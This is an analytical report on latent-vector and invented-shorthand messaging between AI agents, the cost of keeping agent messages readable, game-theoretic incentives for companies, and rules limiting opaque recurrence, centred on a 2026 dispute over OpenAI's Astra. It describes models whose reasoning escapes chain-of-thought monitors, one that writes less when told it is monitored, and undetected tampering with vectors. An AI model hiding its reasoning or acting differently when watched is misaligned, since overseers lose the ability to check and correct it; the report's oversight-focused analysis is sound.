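Mou and colleagues then had three agents debate questions over two rounds, using Llama-3.2-1B (about 1 billion parameters) and 300 questions from each of eight sets. HyLaT agents produced 72 tokens per question, while untrained agents debating in English produced 1,248. HyLaT was also more accurate, averaging 57.8% against 49.5%.

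Most of that difference comes from comparing against an untrained model. When Mou and colleagues trained the same model on the same data but kept everything in English, it produced 505 tokens and reached 58.4% accuracy. Training alone made the debates about 2.5 times shorter and accounted for all of the gain in accuracy. Replacing explanations with vectors made the debates another seven times shorter and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Debates took 1.47 seconds per question with HyLaT and 5.47 seconds with the model trained only in English.

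The words were useful to the agents as well as to people. Another version, which sent only vectors until the final round, used even fewer tokens (57 per question), but its accuracy fell to 56.2%.

In a longer exchange, a seven-round investment game, HyLaT agents also saved tokens, producing 182 compared with 798 for the trained English agents.

### Shorthand that models invent

The last approach keeps ordinary tokens but gives up ordinary language. Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, describe a method called CLSR, in which language models invent and refine their own notations:

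1. Copies of a model study solved questions and propose notations. Each notation comes with a written card that lists its symbols, grammar, rules and meanings.
2. The model uses the notations on new questions, and software picks out solutions that are both correct and short.
3. The model sees those solutions and revises the notations that produced them. By default, this goes on for five generations.
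4. When a new question arrives, the model chooses one notation, combines the answers from several, or works through more than one round.

Pei and colleagues explain the saving with a lower bound on the number of tokens a model must generate:

E[number of tokens] ≥ I / κ,

where I is the information needed to answer with a given accuracy and κ is the most that one token can reveal about the answer. A good notation raises κ by leaving out words that add little. It can't raise κ beyond the ceiling of about 16.6 bits per token, so shorthand has less room for improvement than vectors do in theory.

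The paper claims that CLSR generates three to six times fewer tokens than ordinary chains of thought while maintaining accuracy. Its main results cover four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of questions, 28 comparisons in all. The reduction ranges from 1.6 to 5.0 times, with a median of about 2.8, and is at least three times in only 12 comparisons. The change in accuracy ranges from −3.7 to +1.0 points, with the largest losses on competition mathematics.

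CLSR provides less evidence about messages between agents than its description suggests. Its "agents" are separate runs of a model, each with its own random seed and examples, and they mainly cooperate beforehand, when they develop the notations. In a test with Qwen3-8B, the model then used a single round on most questions, so it was shortening its own reasoning, not exchanging messages with another agent.

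The conference's lay summary of *When LLMs Develop Languages* describes the notations as readable for the models, "without caring about human readability". An overseer could still consult the cards, whereas hidden vectors come with none. Pei and colleagues accept that compact notation may make auditing harder, and suggest that smaller models could write readable explanations of the final output.

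### The results side by side

| Method | Models | Test | Text baseline | Saving | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interlat, full-length vectors (Du and colleagues) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | Household tasks | Full English plan | None for the sender | +3.3 points on familiar tasks, +0.5 on unfamiliar ones |
| Interlat, eight vectors, trained (Du and colleagues) | Same | Same | Same | Message takes 46 times less time to compose | −0.7 points on familiar tasks, −4.5 on unfamiliar ones |
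| LatentMAS, four agents in a chain (Zou and colleagues) | Qwen3 and Llama 3, 3 to 14 billion | Nine sets of questions and coding tasks | Each agent's full reasoning | 71% fewer output tokens, four times as fast overall | About +1.5 points on Qwen3 models |
| RelayCaching (Liu) | Sender and receiver share a model | Maths, code and general knowledge | Same text, processed again | First token up to 4.7 times sooner | No figure in Liu's account |
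| HyLaT (Mou and colleagues) | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Debates on eight sets of questions | English, same training | Seven times fewer tokens, 3.7 times as fast | −0.6 points |
| HyLaT (Mou and colleagues) | Same | Same | English, no training | 17 times fewer tokens, nine times as fast | +8.3 points |
| CLSR (Pei and colleagues) | Four open models, 8 to 32 billion | Seven sets of questions | Ordinary chain of thought | 1.6 to 5.0 times fewer generated tokens | −3.7 to +1.0 points |

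Liu warns that results like these may suffer from publication bias and mismatched baselines. The few tests of one group's method by another also give some reason for caution. Mou and colleagues adapted LatentMAS to allow several rounds of conversation and ran it on the 1-billion-parameter model. It used about a quarter of the tokens of an English debate, but averaged 38% accuracy, compared with 46% for a single agent working alone. They acknowledge that their adaptation may understate the method's performance.

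### What brief English could save

Each saving depends on how much the agents would otherwise have written. In the LatentMAS comparison, the text agents passed on their complete reasoning. On the 2024 AIME problems, the Qwen3-8B text team produced about 38,600 tokens, compared with 12,900 for one copy of the model working alone. A developer trying to cut costs would probably first tell the agents to pass on less text.

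Pei and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much brevity alone would save, although their results concern reasoning, not messages. They tested three prompting methods that keep a model's working short. One of them, Sketch-of-Thought, saved more than four-fifths as many tokens as CLSR in 25 of the 28 comparisons, but it often lost more accuracy. On AIME problems, Qwen3-8B scored 46.1% with ordinary reasoning, 43.7% with CLSR and 38.0% with Sketch-of-Thought. The invented notations saved a few more tokens than brevity alone, but their main benefit was to recover some of the accuracy that brevity had lost.

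Prompting may work less well on very small models. In the debates between 1-billion-parameter agents, prompting the agents to use structured formats such as JSON made them produce 38% more tokens. EcoLANG, which develops rules for economical messages, saved 23% of the tokens at nearly the same accuracy as ordinary English.

Sending vectors doesn't automatically save tokens either. In the same debates, CIPHER, which replaces each word with a blended embedding, reduced the token count by only 9%. The large savings came from methods that replace a message with far fewer vectors than it had words.

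A sender needs eight forward passes to produce an eight-vector message in Interlat, and about as many to write "Change the form and leave the server alone." The vectors are only worth using if they give the receiver more information than the sentence does. The English agents in Interlat's main comparison worked from complete plans hundreds of tokens long, so the results don't show whether a well-chosen sentence would have done as well.

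HyLaT provides the strongest evidence that vectors can carry something extra, because its agents were nearly as accurate as agents trained to communicate in English while using a seventh of the tokens. But Mou and colleagues didn't test the closest alternative, a model trained to give its reasons in ten words of English.

### One message or the whole job

A faster message speeds up a job only to the extent that the job consists of sending messages. If composing messages takes a fraction p of the total time, and a new method makes that part s times as fast, the whole job becomes

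1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a coding agent and a testing agent spend 20% of their time composing messages. Interlat's 24-fold speed-up would then make the job about 1.24 times as fast. Even messages that took no time at all could only make it 1.25 times as fast, because the agents would still have to read files, reason and run tests. If messages took up 80% of the time, the job would be about 4.3 times as fast.

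The LatentMAS and HyLaT figures for time cover complete runs, so they already include this effect. But in these runs the agents answer questions and do little except reason and report to each other. Du and colleagues deliberately excluded tools, document searches and longer debates from their experiments. None of these studies measures the share of time that agents spend on messages in real software projects, which a developer would need to know to predict how much time it would save.

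CLSR's token totals also leave out the cards, 500 to 2,000 tokens long, that the model has to read before it uses a notation. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B generated 154 fewer tokens per question with CLSR, so even the shortest card adds more tokens than the notation saves. CLSR may still save money, because reading a token takes much less time than generating one and a developer can cache the card for reuse. Developing the notations also took several days on eight GPUs, though a developer could spread that computation over many questions.

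The speed gains also depend on the hardware and software used. Mou and colleagues ran each test on a single chip, so moving a message took almost no time. HyLaT also doesn't yet work with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models efficiently, so its speed advantage may differ in a commercial system. Zou and colleagues ran their text teams on vLLM, and LatentMAS was still 2.6 to 7 times as fast.

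### Small, open and mostly identical models

The experiments on latent messages described above used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, and CLSR's main tests used models with up to 32 billion. Leading commercial models are much larger. HyLaT's agents were especially weak. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they averaged 33.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. A single agent scored 34.0%, so on this test debate produced no gain in accuracy that vector messages could preserve.

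Larger models could benefit more or less than the ones in these experiments. They compute more numbers for each token, and teams of them may work on problems where a wider channel helps. But they may also be better at choosing which facts to put in a short message, which would reduce the value of vectors.

Most latent methods, including LatentMAS, still require the sender and receiver to run on the same model, but hidden vectors can work between different models. Du and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to use vectors from Qwen2.5-7B, and it completed 71.4% of unfamiliar tasks, compared with 70.9% using vectors from its own model family. Mou and colleagues connected a small Llama model and a small Qwen model by giving each agent an additional adapter.

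Both connections required training for the specific models, so they don't show that agents could exchange vectors with an unfamiliar model. Even shorthand was partly specific to the model that developed it. When Pei and colleagues gave one model notations developed by another, accuracy usually fell, and it fell most when a stronger model used notations from a weaker one.

Outside researchers can't easily test Interlat and similar methods on frontier models, because the methods need access to internal numbers that companies don't expose. Liu's survey, which covers work up to 15 July 2026, includes one method, BIGMAS, that was tested on six frontier models. Its agents read from and write to a shared workspace, but Liu couldn't establish exactly how the workspace stores information, so this isn't clear evidence of latent communication between frontier models.

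The survey also describes no commercial product in which agents exchange latent messages, and it lists real-world deployment among the field's open problems. Companies could already be using latent messages internally without publishing anything about them.

### Whether practice is moving toward a hybrid

Liu writes that "the field has converged on a hybrid view", in which agents use natural language for output that people need to oversee and latent messages for intermediate work between themselves. Liu cites nothing to support this. Hardly any of the survey's 18 methods combine words and vectors in the same message, and the survey presents hybrid protocols as a subject for future research. The claim is better read as a view of where researchers are heading than as a finding about what developers do.

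The word "hybrid" also covers two different arrangements. LatentMAS would count as hybrid by Liu's description because its last agent writes the answer in words, but an overseer couldn't read any of the messages that led to that answer. HyLaT puts some words in every message, so an overseer could at least follow what each agent concluded and when it changed its mind.

HyLaT's text still leaves out most of the reasons, because its training puts explanations into vectors and only the answer into text. A testing agent might write "Change the form" and send its doubts about the server in unreadable vectors. Mou and colleagues found that the vectors agents produced in the second round attended mainly to the other agent's earlier vectors. They acknowledge that attention patterns don't prove what caused an output, but this one suggests that much of the exchange took place outside the text.

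An overseer also cannot assume that the words and the vectors agree. Liu cites *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) as evidence that checking only the visible text can miss tampering with a cache. Liu therefore recommends using cryptography to tie each visible statement to the vectors sent with it. This would reveal whether anyone altered the vectors in transit, but not whether the sender's words matched them in the first place.

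## How large a legibility tax competitors would pay

The legibility tax is the savings a company gives up by keeping its agents' messages readable instead of using a cheaper format. Researchers who study chains of thought usually call it the monitorability tax. Its size strongly affects whether companies would follow a rule requiring readable messages. A developer can make up for costs that are a few per cent higher, but it can hardly compete with a rival that runs ten times as many agents on the same chips.

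### The tax on messages

Suppose messages account for a share f of the cost of running a team of agents, and a latent format makes them g times cheaper. If the team costs 1 with readable messages, it costs 1 − f + f/g with latent ones. Readable messages therefore make the system

1 / (1 − f + f/g)

times as expensive. The earlier formula for the speed of a whole job has the same form. With f = 0.2 and g = 5, the latent team costs 0.8 + 0.04 = 0.84, so the tax is 1/0.84, or about 1.19. The company pays 19% more for the same work.

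Even free messages would save only the share f, so the tax can't exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 1.25 in this example.

| Share of cost spent on messages (f) | Tax if latent messages are five times cheaper | Tax if latent messages are free |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.57 | 10 |

A better format hardly matters when it affects only a small share of the total cost. Private reasoning usually takes a far larger share than messages do. In the LatentMAS experiments, a single agent wrote about 12,900 tokens on competition problems whose answers have at most three digits, so nearly all of its output was reasoning. If reasoning made up 90% of the total cost, a better format for it could cut that total by at most a factor of ten. A rule that covered reasoning could therefore cost a company much more than one that covered only messages.

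### How much teams spend on messages

Estimates of f are rough, because studies that report a team's total tokens mix messages with each agent's own reasoning. *PACE* (2026), which compares adding agents with letting one agent think longer, describes how the overhead grows. With a total budget of B tokens, K agents and T rounds of conversation, each agent has

B_eff = max(0, (B − ΣC_k) / (K × T))

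tokens to think with each time it speaks. C_k is agent k's scaffolding: its instructions, its role header and the message history that the software keeps repeating to it. Suppose four agents talk for three rounds on a budget of 20,000 tokens, and each needs 2,000 tokens of scaffolding. That leaves 12,000 tokens for 12 turns, or 1,000 per turn. A single agent with 500 tokens of scaffolding could spend 19,500 on its one turn.

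Scaffolding takes 40% of the team's budget in this example, but a latent format would remove only part of it, since the agents would still need their instructions. The repeated history can be the larger part of the scaffolding. If each of the four agents writes a 300-token message per round, the team writes 3,600 tokens over three rounds. If every agent also rereads the whole discussion before the second and third rounds, the team reads 14,400. Reading costs less than writing, especially from a cache, so rereading accounts for a smaller share of the cost than these counts suggest.

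*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) reports token totals on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. A single agent used 97,000 tokens, a team that had learned when to communicate used 112,000, and other teams used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. If a latent format could remove every token beyond the single agent's 97,000, the legibility tax would be a factor of 1.15 for the trained team and between 5 and 28 for the others. These upper limits are generous because the extra tokens include reasoning that several agents repeated.

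The range is wide because the tax depends heavily on what a developer compares latent messages with. A company under pressure to cut costs would first shorten its agents' text. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) presents a protocol, PACT, in which each message only updates the team's shared record with information that later agents need to act, rather than summarising the sender's private reasoning. On SWE-agent, a system for fixing software problems, PACT cut the tokens used per solved problem by 47% without any training. If most of that saving came from messages and the history they accumulate in, those made up nearly half of the tokens to begin with.

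*Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) lists token savings reported by several other teams. For example, SupervisorAgent saves about 29.5% by filtering out inefficient steps, and S²-MAD saves up to 94.5% by letting agents in a debate pass on only new points. The larger figure is a best case, but it suggests that messages can account for almost all the tokens in a debate and that most of them are redundant.

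Shorter written messages lower the tax. Suppose messages make up 60% of a readable team's cost, and latent messages would cost a fifth as much. If the readable team costs 1, the latent team costs 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52, and the tax is 1/0.52, or about 1.92. If the company halves the cost of its written messages, the readable team costs 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, and the tax falls to 0.7/0.52, or about 1.35. A company could also avoid messages by using a single agent. *PACE* cites a finding that single agents match or beat debating teams at answering questions when both use the same number of thinking tokens. Where that holds, a developer that gave up latent messages could use one agent with a readable chain of thought and lose little.

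Published figures therefore support a tax on messages of perhaps 1.1 to 2 for a well-run team. That range is a judgement from indirect evidence, and a team that has to exchange far more information than the teams in those figures could fall outside it.

### What the formula leaves out

The ceiling assumes that both teams do equally good work. If latent messages also help agents succeed more often, the relevant cost is the cost per solved task, and the tax becomes

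(s_L / s_T) / (1 − f + f/g),

where s_L and s_T are the success rates with latent and text messages. Suppose the latent team solves 66% of its tasks and the text team 60%. With f = 0.2 and g = 5, the tax is 1.1/0.84, or about 1.31, which is already above the ceiling of 1.25. If latent agents could solve problems that text agents never solve, spending more on text agents wouldn't close the gap at all.

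Experiments so far have found mostly small gains in accuracy, but they used small models. Anyone who forecasts a large tax on messages must expect either that messages will make up most of the cost or that larger models will gain much more accuracy.

If a monitor that reads every message adds 5% to the cost of the readable team, the tax in the first example rises from 1.19 to 1.25. But a company that wanted the same insight into latent messages would have to translate them, which with present tools takes far more computation than reading text. Text could therefore be cheaper for a company that checks most of its agents' messages, and the tax falls mainly on companies that would not otherwise check them.

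### Estimates for neuralese in general

Delaney, Guest and Araujo informally asked a mixed group of technical AI safety researchers how much more efficient neuralese would be by the time of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). The median respondent's median estimate was a tenfold gain, but respondents disagreed very widely. The question was mainly about models that reason without a chain of thought. Respondents answered before any leading company had released a model with opaque recurrence. Nobody can measure the gain until a neuralese model outperforms the best models that reason in text.

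Delaney guessed that coordination would probably fail if the gain were more than about threefold. Under the message formula, the tax from messages alone would reach three if messages took up two-thirds of a team's cost and latent messages were free. If latent messages were only five times cheaper, the share would have to be 83%. A tenfold tax would require at least 90%. If both Delaney's guess and the survey are roughly right, a rule on messages could hold while a rule on reasoning failed.

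If a company's effective computing power, counting both new chips and better algorithms, doubles every year, a 1.19-fold tax sets it back by about three months, a threefold tax by 19 months, and a tenfold tax by 40 months. Even three months could matter in a close race, since OpenBrain's lead in *AI 2027* was only two months. But few companies would abandon a useful safeguard to regain three months if they trusted their rivals to bear the same delay.

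Estimates for the kind of looping used in Astra are mostly below the survey's median. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a guess that running the same block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.3 to 1.7 times as many parameters. At 1.38, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. A commenter on the essay interpreted the research on Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter looped model, as showing a speedup of about 30%, all from better use of memory. The studies Kahn cites report computing savings of 50% to 90%, which would amount to a tax of a factor of two to ten.

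These estimates measure different things, because a model that saves memory doesn't necessarily save computation. The larger figures also don't fit well with how developers use looping. According to an AI-written literature summary in the essay, a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters averaged 32 loops in training, a later model called Ouro used four, and Loopie uses two. If more loops helped a lot, the bigger models would probably use more. So a limit of a few loops seems to be only a small disadvantage for now, although nobody has published a test at the scale of the leading models.

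### How OpenAI measured its tax

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers studied how much a developer would have to give up to get reasoning that is easier to monitor. They compared models that all write out their reasoning, rather than comparing text with neuralese.

Researchers trained a family of models whose pre-training computation varied about a hundredfold, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. They ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how long a model reasons before it answers. For each combination of model and effort level, they recorded monitorability and capability, measured as the average pass rate on three tests of science, mathematics and programming.

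The monitorability score, written g-mean², is a product of two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR,

where TPR is the share of real cases of a behaviour that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it never clears anyone, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

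A small model that thought for a long time could match the capability of a large one that thought briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI's explanation is that a large model does more computation per token, so more of its thinking can take place without appearing in the text. Running the smaller model for longer takes extra computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. It also uses the term for the capability a developer loses by making this choice on a fixed budget. OpenAI marks the multipliers for the extra computation on a chart but describes the loss of capability only as small.

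The researchers trained each model only once, and their "medium" model was clearly off the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off may differ on unfamiliar work. The researchers also left out waiting time, which could matter more to customers than computation. A small model that writes a long chain of thought may take longer to answer.

OpenAI also found an option that takes less compute. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave a monitor the reasoning behind its reply. This generally improved monitoring, especially for models that had thought only briefly. A developer would need the extra compute only when it wanted to look more closely.

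None of this measures a tax on messages between agents. A team could make a comparable choice by replacing a few large agents with more small ones, which would have to write more to each other. OpenAI didn't test that, and the overhead described in *PACE* suggests it could be inefficient.

### When companies would hold back

Whether a company would pay the tax depends on what its rivals do and on how soon they would notice if it stopped. Game theorists study such situations as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice many times and can react to each other's earlier decisions.

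Suppose several companies have promised to keep their agents' messages readable. Each earns C per period while all of them keep the promise. A company that secretly switches to latent messages earns a higher profit, D, per period while the others stay with text. After k periods the others find out and switch too, and every company then earns P per period. Each company discounts later profits by a factor of δ per period, where δ is between 0 and 1.

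A company that keeps its promise forever earns

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ).

A company that switches earns D for k periods and P afterwards, which is worth

D(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏP / (1 − δ).

Keeping the promise is at least as good if C ≥ D(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏP. Moving the terms around gives

δᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P).

The top of the fraction is what a company gains by switching alone, and the bottom is what it loses when the others follow. Since δ is less than 1, δᵏ shrinks as k grows, so slow detection makes the condition harder to meet.

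An illustrative example uses C = 10, D = 14, P = 6 and δ = 0.9. A company with revenue of 35 and computing costs of 25 earns 10 (C). If it alone switches to latent messages, its computing costs fall by 16%, as worked out earlier, which saves 4. It also gains 4 from customers it wins from rivals and loses 4 through incidents and errors it can no longer trace, so it earns 14 (D). If every company switches, competition passes the savings on to customers and no company wins customers from another. Each still loses 4 through incidents and errors, so each earns 6 (P).

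The right-hand side is then 4/8, or 0.5. Restraint holds if rivals take six periods to notice a switch (k = 6), because 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53, and fails if they take seven, because 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. Keeping the promise is worth 100 in total, compared with about 97.5 for switching when k = 6 and about 101.7 when k = 7.

The next table shows the longest delay at which restraint still holds, in periods, with C and P unchanged.

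| Profit from switching alone (D) | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 12 | 4 | 10 | 21 |
| 14 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| 18 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

A larger tax raises D and leaves less time to catch a company that has switched. Impatience has a similar effect. A company that expects the race to be decided within a year or two, perhaps by the first AI that can improve itself, has little reason to value later profits, so its δ is low.

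Six periods give rivals a year and a half if each period is three months, or half a year if each is one month. Redwood Research suggests that companies share evidence about monitorability, and let outsiders review it, every half year. A company that switched just after one report might go unnoticed until the next, and its rivals would then need time to respond. It would keep its lead while they caught up, so k has to include their response time as well as the time they take to notice.

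Competitors could respond quickly to a switch to latent messages, since sharing caches doesn't require a new training run. A new architecture for reasoning takes much longer to copy. But a switch to latent messages may also be harder to spot if it happens inside a company's own data centre.

False alarms also make the agreement harder to sustain. Suppose that in each period there is a 5% chance that companies wrongly conclude that someone has switched, and all of them abandon text. The agreement then survives each period with 95% probability, so the condition keeps the same form, with 0.95 × δ in place of δ. At δ = 0.9, the longest workable delay falls from six periods to four.

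Such an alarm may have nearly occurred in September 2026. After The Information reported that Astra used recurrent depth, Pachocki wrote that he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting" and said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Publishing that figure was an easy way to reassure rivals, though outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for it.

The condition also has to hold for every company in the agreement. A trailing company might earn only 4 by keeping the promise, 12 by switching alone and 3 once every company has switched. It would break its promise if its rivals took more than one period to react. Companies that are behind are therefore likely to have the most to gain from breaking a rule.

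The model may be wrong to assume that companies are worse off once everyone has switched. Cheaper agents could attract so many new customers that each company earns more than before, or the harm from unreadable messages could fall mostly on outsiders, as much of it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. P would then be greater than C. With P = 11, the right-hand side becomes 4/3, which δᵏ can never reach, even if rivals notice at once. The threat of a general switch would no longer deter anyone, because every company would welcome it. Companies would then hold back only under outside pressure, such as a law, liability for damage or customers who refuse to buy.

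### What developers have paid so far

The closest real case is OpenAI's handling of Astra, in which the company seems to have accepted only part of the legibility tax. It limited the model's looping, though it hasn't published how much performance it gave up by doing so, and it released the model despite the fall in monitorability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company called the decline serious.

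Commentators disagree about what this shows. *Caution*, an opinion column in Mint, treats it as a decision by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to pursue a commercial edge despite his promises about safety. Pachocki says the worsening trend doesn't depend on changes in architecture. If he is right, OpenAI didn't trade readability for looping, but it still chose to release a more capable model that was harder to oversee. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him as writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring, which remains its main bet, is "progressively diminishing".

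Some of the remedies Pachocki described to reporters would cost money. One was to make models "more verbose" in their reasoning, which means paying for tokens the model doesn't need to reach its answer. OpenAI also said it was deploying Astra with additional monitoring of its chain of thought.

The Chinese company DeepSeek may also have accepted a legibility tax voluntarily. Delaney understands that it put considerable effort into making the reasoning of its R1 model more readable, which suggests that a developer can do this without a rule when the tax is modest.

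Other researchers worry more about the precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote before Pachocki's statement that, if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Kokotajlo replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Ryan Greenblatt, also an AI safety researcher, raised the possibility that the number of loops is a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now. If so, OpenAI could increase the number almost immediately when a competitor gained ground. This ability to respond quickly would make its threat to retaliate more credible and deter rivals from switching first, but it could also let an agreement collapse within weeks.

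The industry's advice allows for such exceptions. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include leading AI developers, recommends that companies avoid training chains of thought to "look nice". It qualifies this with "all else equal" and "where appropriate", so a company that found the practice burdensome could stop without going against the advice.

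## What a rule would forbid and how compliance could be checked

Companies can't follow a rule, or tell when a rival has broken it, unless they agree on what it forbids. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed that they had not agreed. Critics accused OpenAI of crossing a line, and OpenAI defended itself with a figure that made sense only if the line was defined differently.

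### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, citing an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Astral Codex Ten explains the technique with a four-layer model. The data pass through layers 1, 2 and 3, go back through layers 2 and 3 twice more, and finish in layer 4. The developer stores only four layers, but the data go through eight layers of processing before the model has to write anything.

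The report alarmed safety researchers. Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who wrote that if it was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше*, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, feared that scaling up the technique could make AI reasoning impossible to monitor. It also reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed similar approaches. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) found that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because they expected other companies to copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

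Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and promised more details about the architecture later. Astral Codex Ten reconstructs the argument behind that figure. Repeating a layer gives a model as much uninterrupted processing as adding a new one. Developers had added layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, without much protest from safety researchers. On this view, a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary model of the same depth.

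Outsiders couldn't check the figure, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Comparing Astra with GPT-4 may also understate the increase in depth. Redwood Research considers it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced.

Besides the fall in monitorability and Astra's greater control over its written reasoning, the system card OpenAI published on 3 September reported that Astra could complete many more tasks with no chain of thought. Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote much less when researchers told it that its reasoning was being monitored. Yet in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many of the more serious misbehaviour warnings as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could therefore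 describe the model as both better behaved and harder to monitor.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the decline came from looping. Pachocki attributes the trend to causes other than architecture, but OpenAI's own November study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Redwood Research calls the cause unclear and says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

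Other companies have since reported similar trouble. Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon model as "more challenging" to monitor than its predecessors, but still found the model's reasoning legible. Anthropic raised concerns about its most powerful models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy updated in November, notes that OpenAI still hadn't categorically confirmed Astra's looped design.

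### A ban on opaque loops

A categorical rule forbids a kind of design outright. For private reasoning, it would forbid a model from feeding its internal state back through its layers without first turning it into text. For messages, it would forbid agents from sending each other anything except text. Astra would break the rule on reasoning if it fed its internal state back this way even once, so checking compliance would not require knowing how many layers GPT-4 has.

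Supporters compare such a rule to the taboo on nuclear weapons. Everyone can recognise the line between nuclear and conventional weapons, even though the smallest nuclear bombs are less powerful than the largest conventional ones. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that once countries accept small nuclear weapons, they have no natural place to stop. The line between no loops and one loop is just as easy to recognise, whereas a limit of three loops would be arbitrary.

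The ban only partly covers the danger, though, because a model can also gain depth from more layers. A 60-layer model that runs its layers twice has about the same depth as an ordinary 120-layer model, but the ban forbids only the looped one. In principle, a developer could comply by building an ordinary model with 1,000 layers. Supporters can answer that stacking so many layers is technically difficult, so companies are much more likely to gain depth through loops.

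Some designs are also hard to classify. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, carries a hidden state from token to token, which seems to be the kind of recurrence a ban would cover. The open model Kimi K3 uses a related method. Redwood Research points out that both can produce the same output through a parallel calculation only moderately deeper than a transformer's. A literal ban on recurrence would still forbid them, and exempting them would again require a numerical limit on depth.

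Anti-doping authorities handle a similar problem by combining a general ban on doping with numerical limits for some substances, because athletes' bodies contain them naturally. A test below the limit doesn't prove innocence. The cyclist Lance Armstrong boasted that he had never failed a test, but officials eventually punished him on the testimony of his teammates. Companies could likewise ban opaque recurrence and use a measure of depth to settle doubtful cases.

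### A limit on depth

A threshold rule allows a design up to a stated limit. Opaque serial depth is the leading candidate for the measure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate it in three steps:

1. Break the model's computation into simple operations that take at most two numbers each.
2. Mark the points where a person can read the result, such as the input and output tokens.
3. Find the longest chain of operations that runs from one marked point to another without passing through a third.

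Operations that can happen at the same time count as one round. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because a chip can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two middle layers of four units each, and one output. In the first middle layer, each unit multiplies the input by a learned number and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps. In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers, adds them in two rounds and applies the function, which takes 4 steps. The output multiplies four numbers and adds them, which takes 3. The depth is

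2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

If a developer ran the second middle layer three times, the depth would be 2 + (3 × 4) + 3 = 17, the same as in a network with three separate layers in that position. A depth limit therefore treats loops and added layers alike, as Pachocki's reply did.

For an ordinary transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ T + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of each hidden state, T is the number of tokens the model can read at once, and both logarithms round up. A model with 100 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and room for about a million tokens has a depth of roughly 100 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 8,500. Writing a long chain of thought doesn't raise this figure, because every token is a readable point. Running all the layers twice between tokens raises it to 17,000. A model that took 1,000 reasoning steps in hidden vectors,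 as a scaled-up Coconut might, would reach 8.5 million.

These figures are upper limits, because another arrangement of the same computation might be shallower, and nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest one. They also depend heavily on the method. For Google's small open model Gemma 3 1B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with an automatic calculator. Redwood Research got 1,954 for the same model, partly because its method lets each operation be any function of two 32-bit numbers. A rule that set a depth limit without specifying how to calculate depth would therefore be nearly meaningless. Redwood recommends that companies with secret designs report depth as a multiple of some open model's depth, calculated the same way. Pachocki also gave a multiple, but of a model whose depth is secret.

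No company has proposed a number for the depth limit. Redwood Research estimates that depth grows by about 22% a year as developers scale up ordinary transformers, so it doubles every three to four years. A limit at twice today's depth would leave room for three to four years of ordinary growth, but a developer could reach it immediately by looping its model twice. A tighter limit would soon restrict ordinary models as well. Almost any limit, however, would separate a few loops from thousands of latent steps. A threshold is therefore much better at stopping a wholesale move to neuralese than at preventing designs like Astra's.

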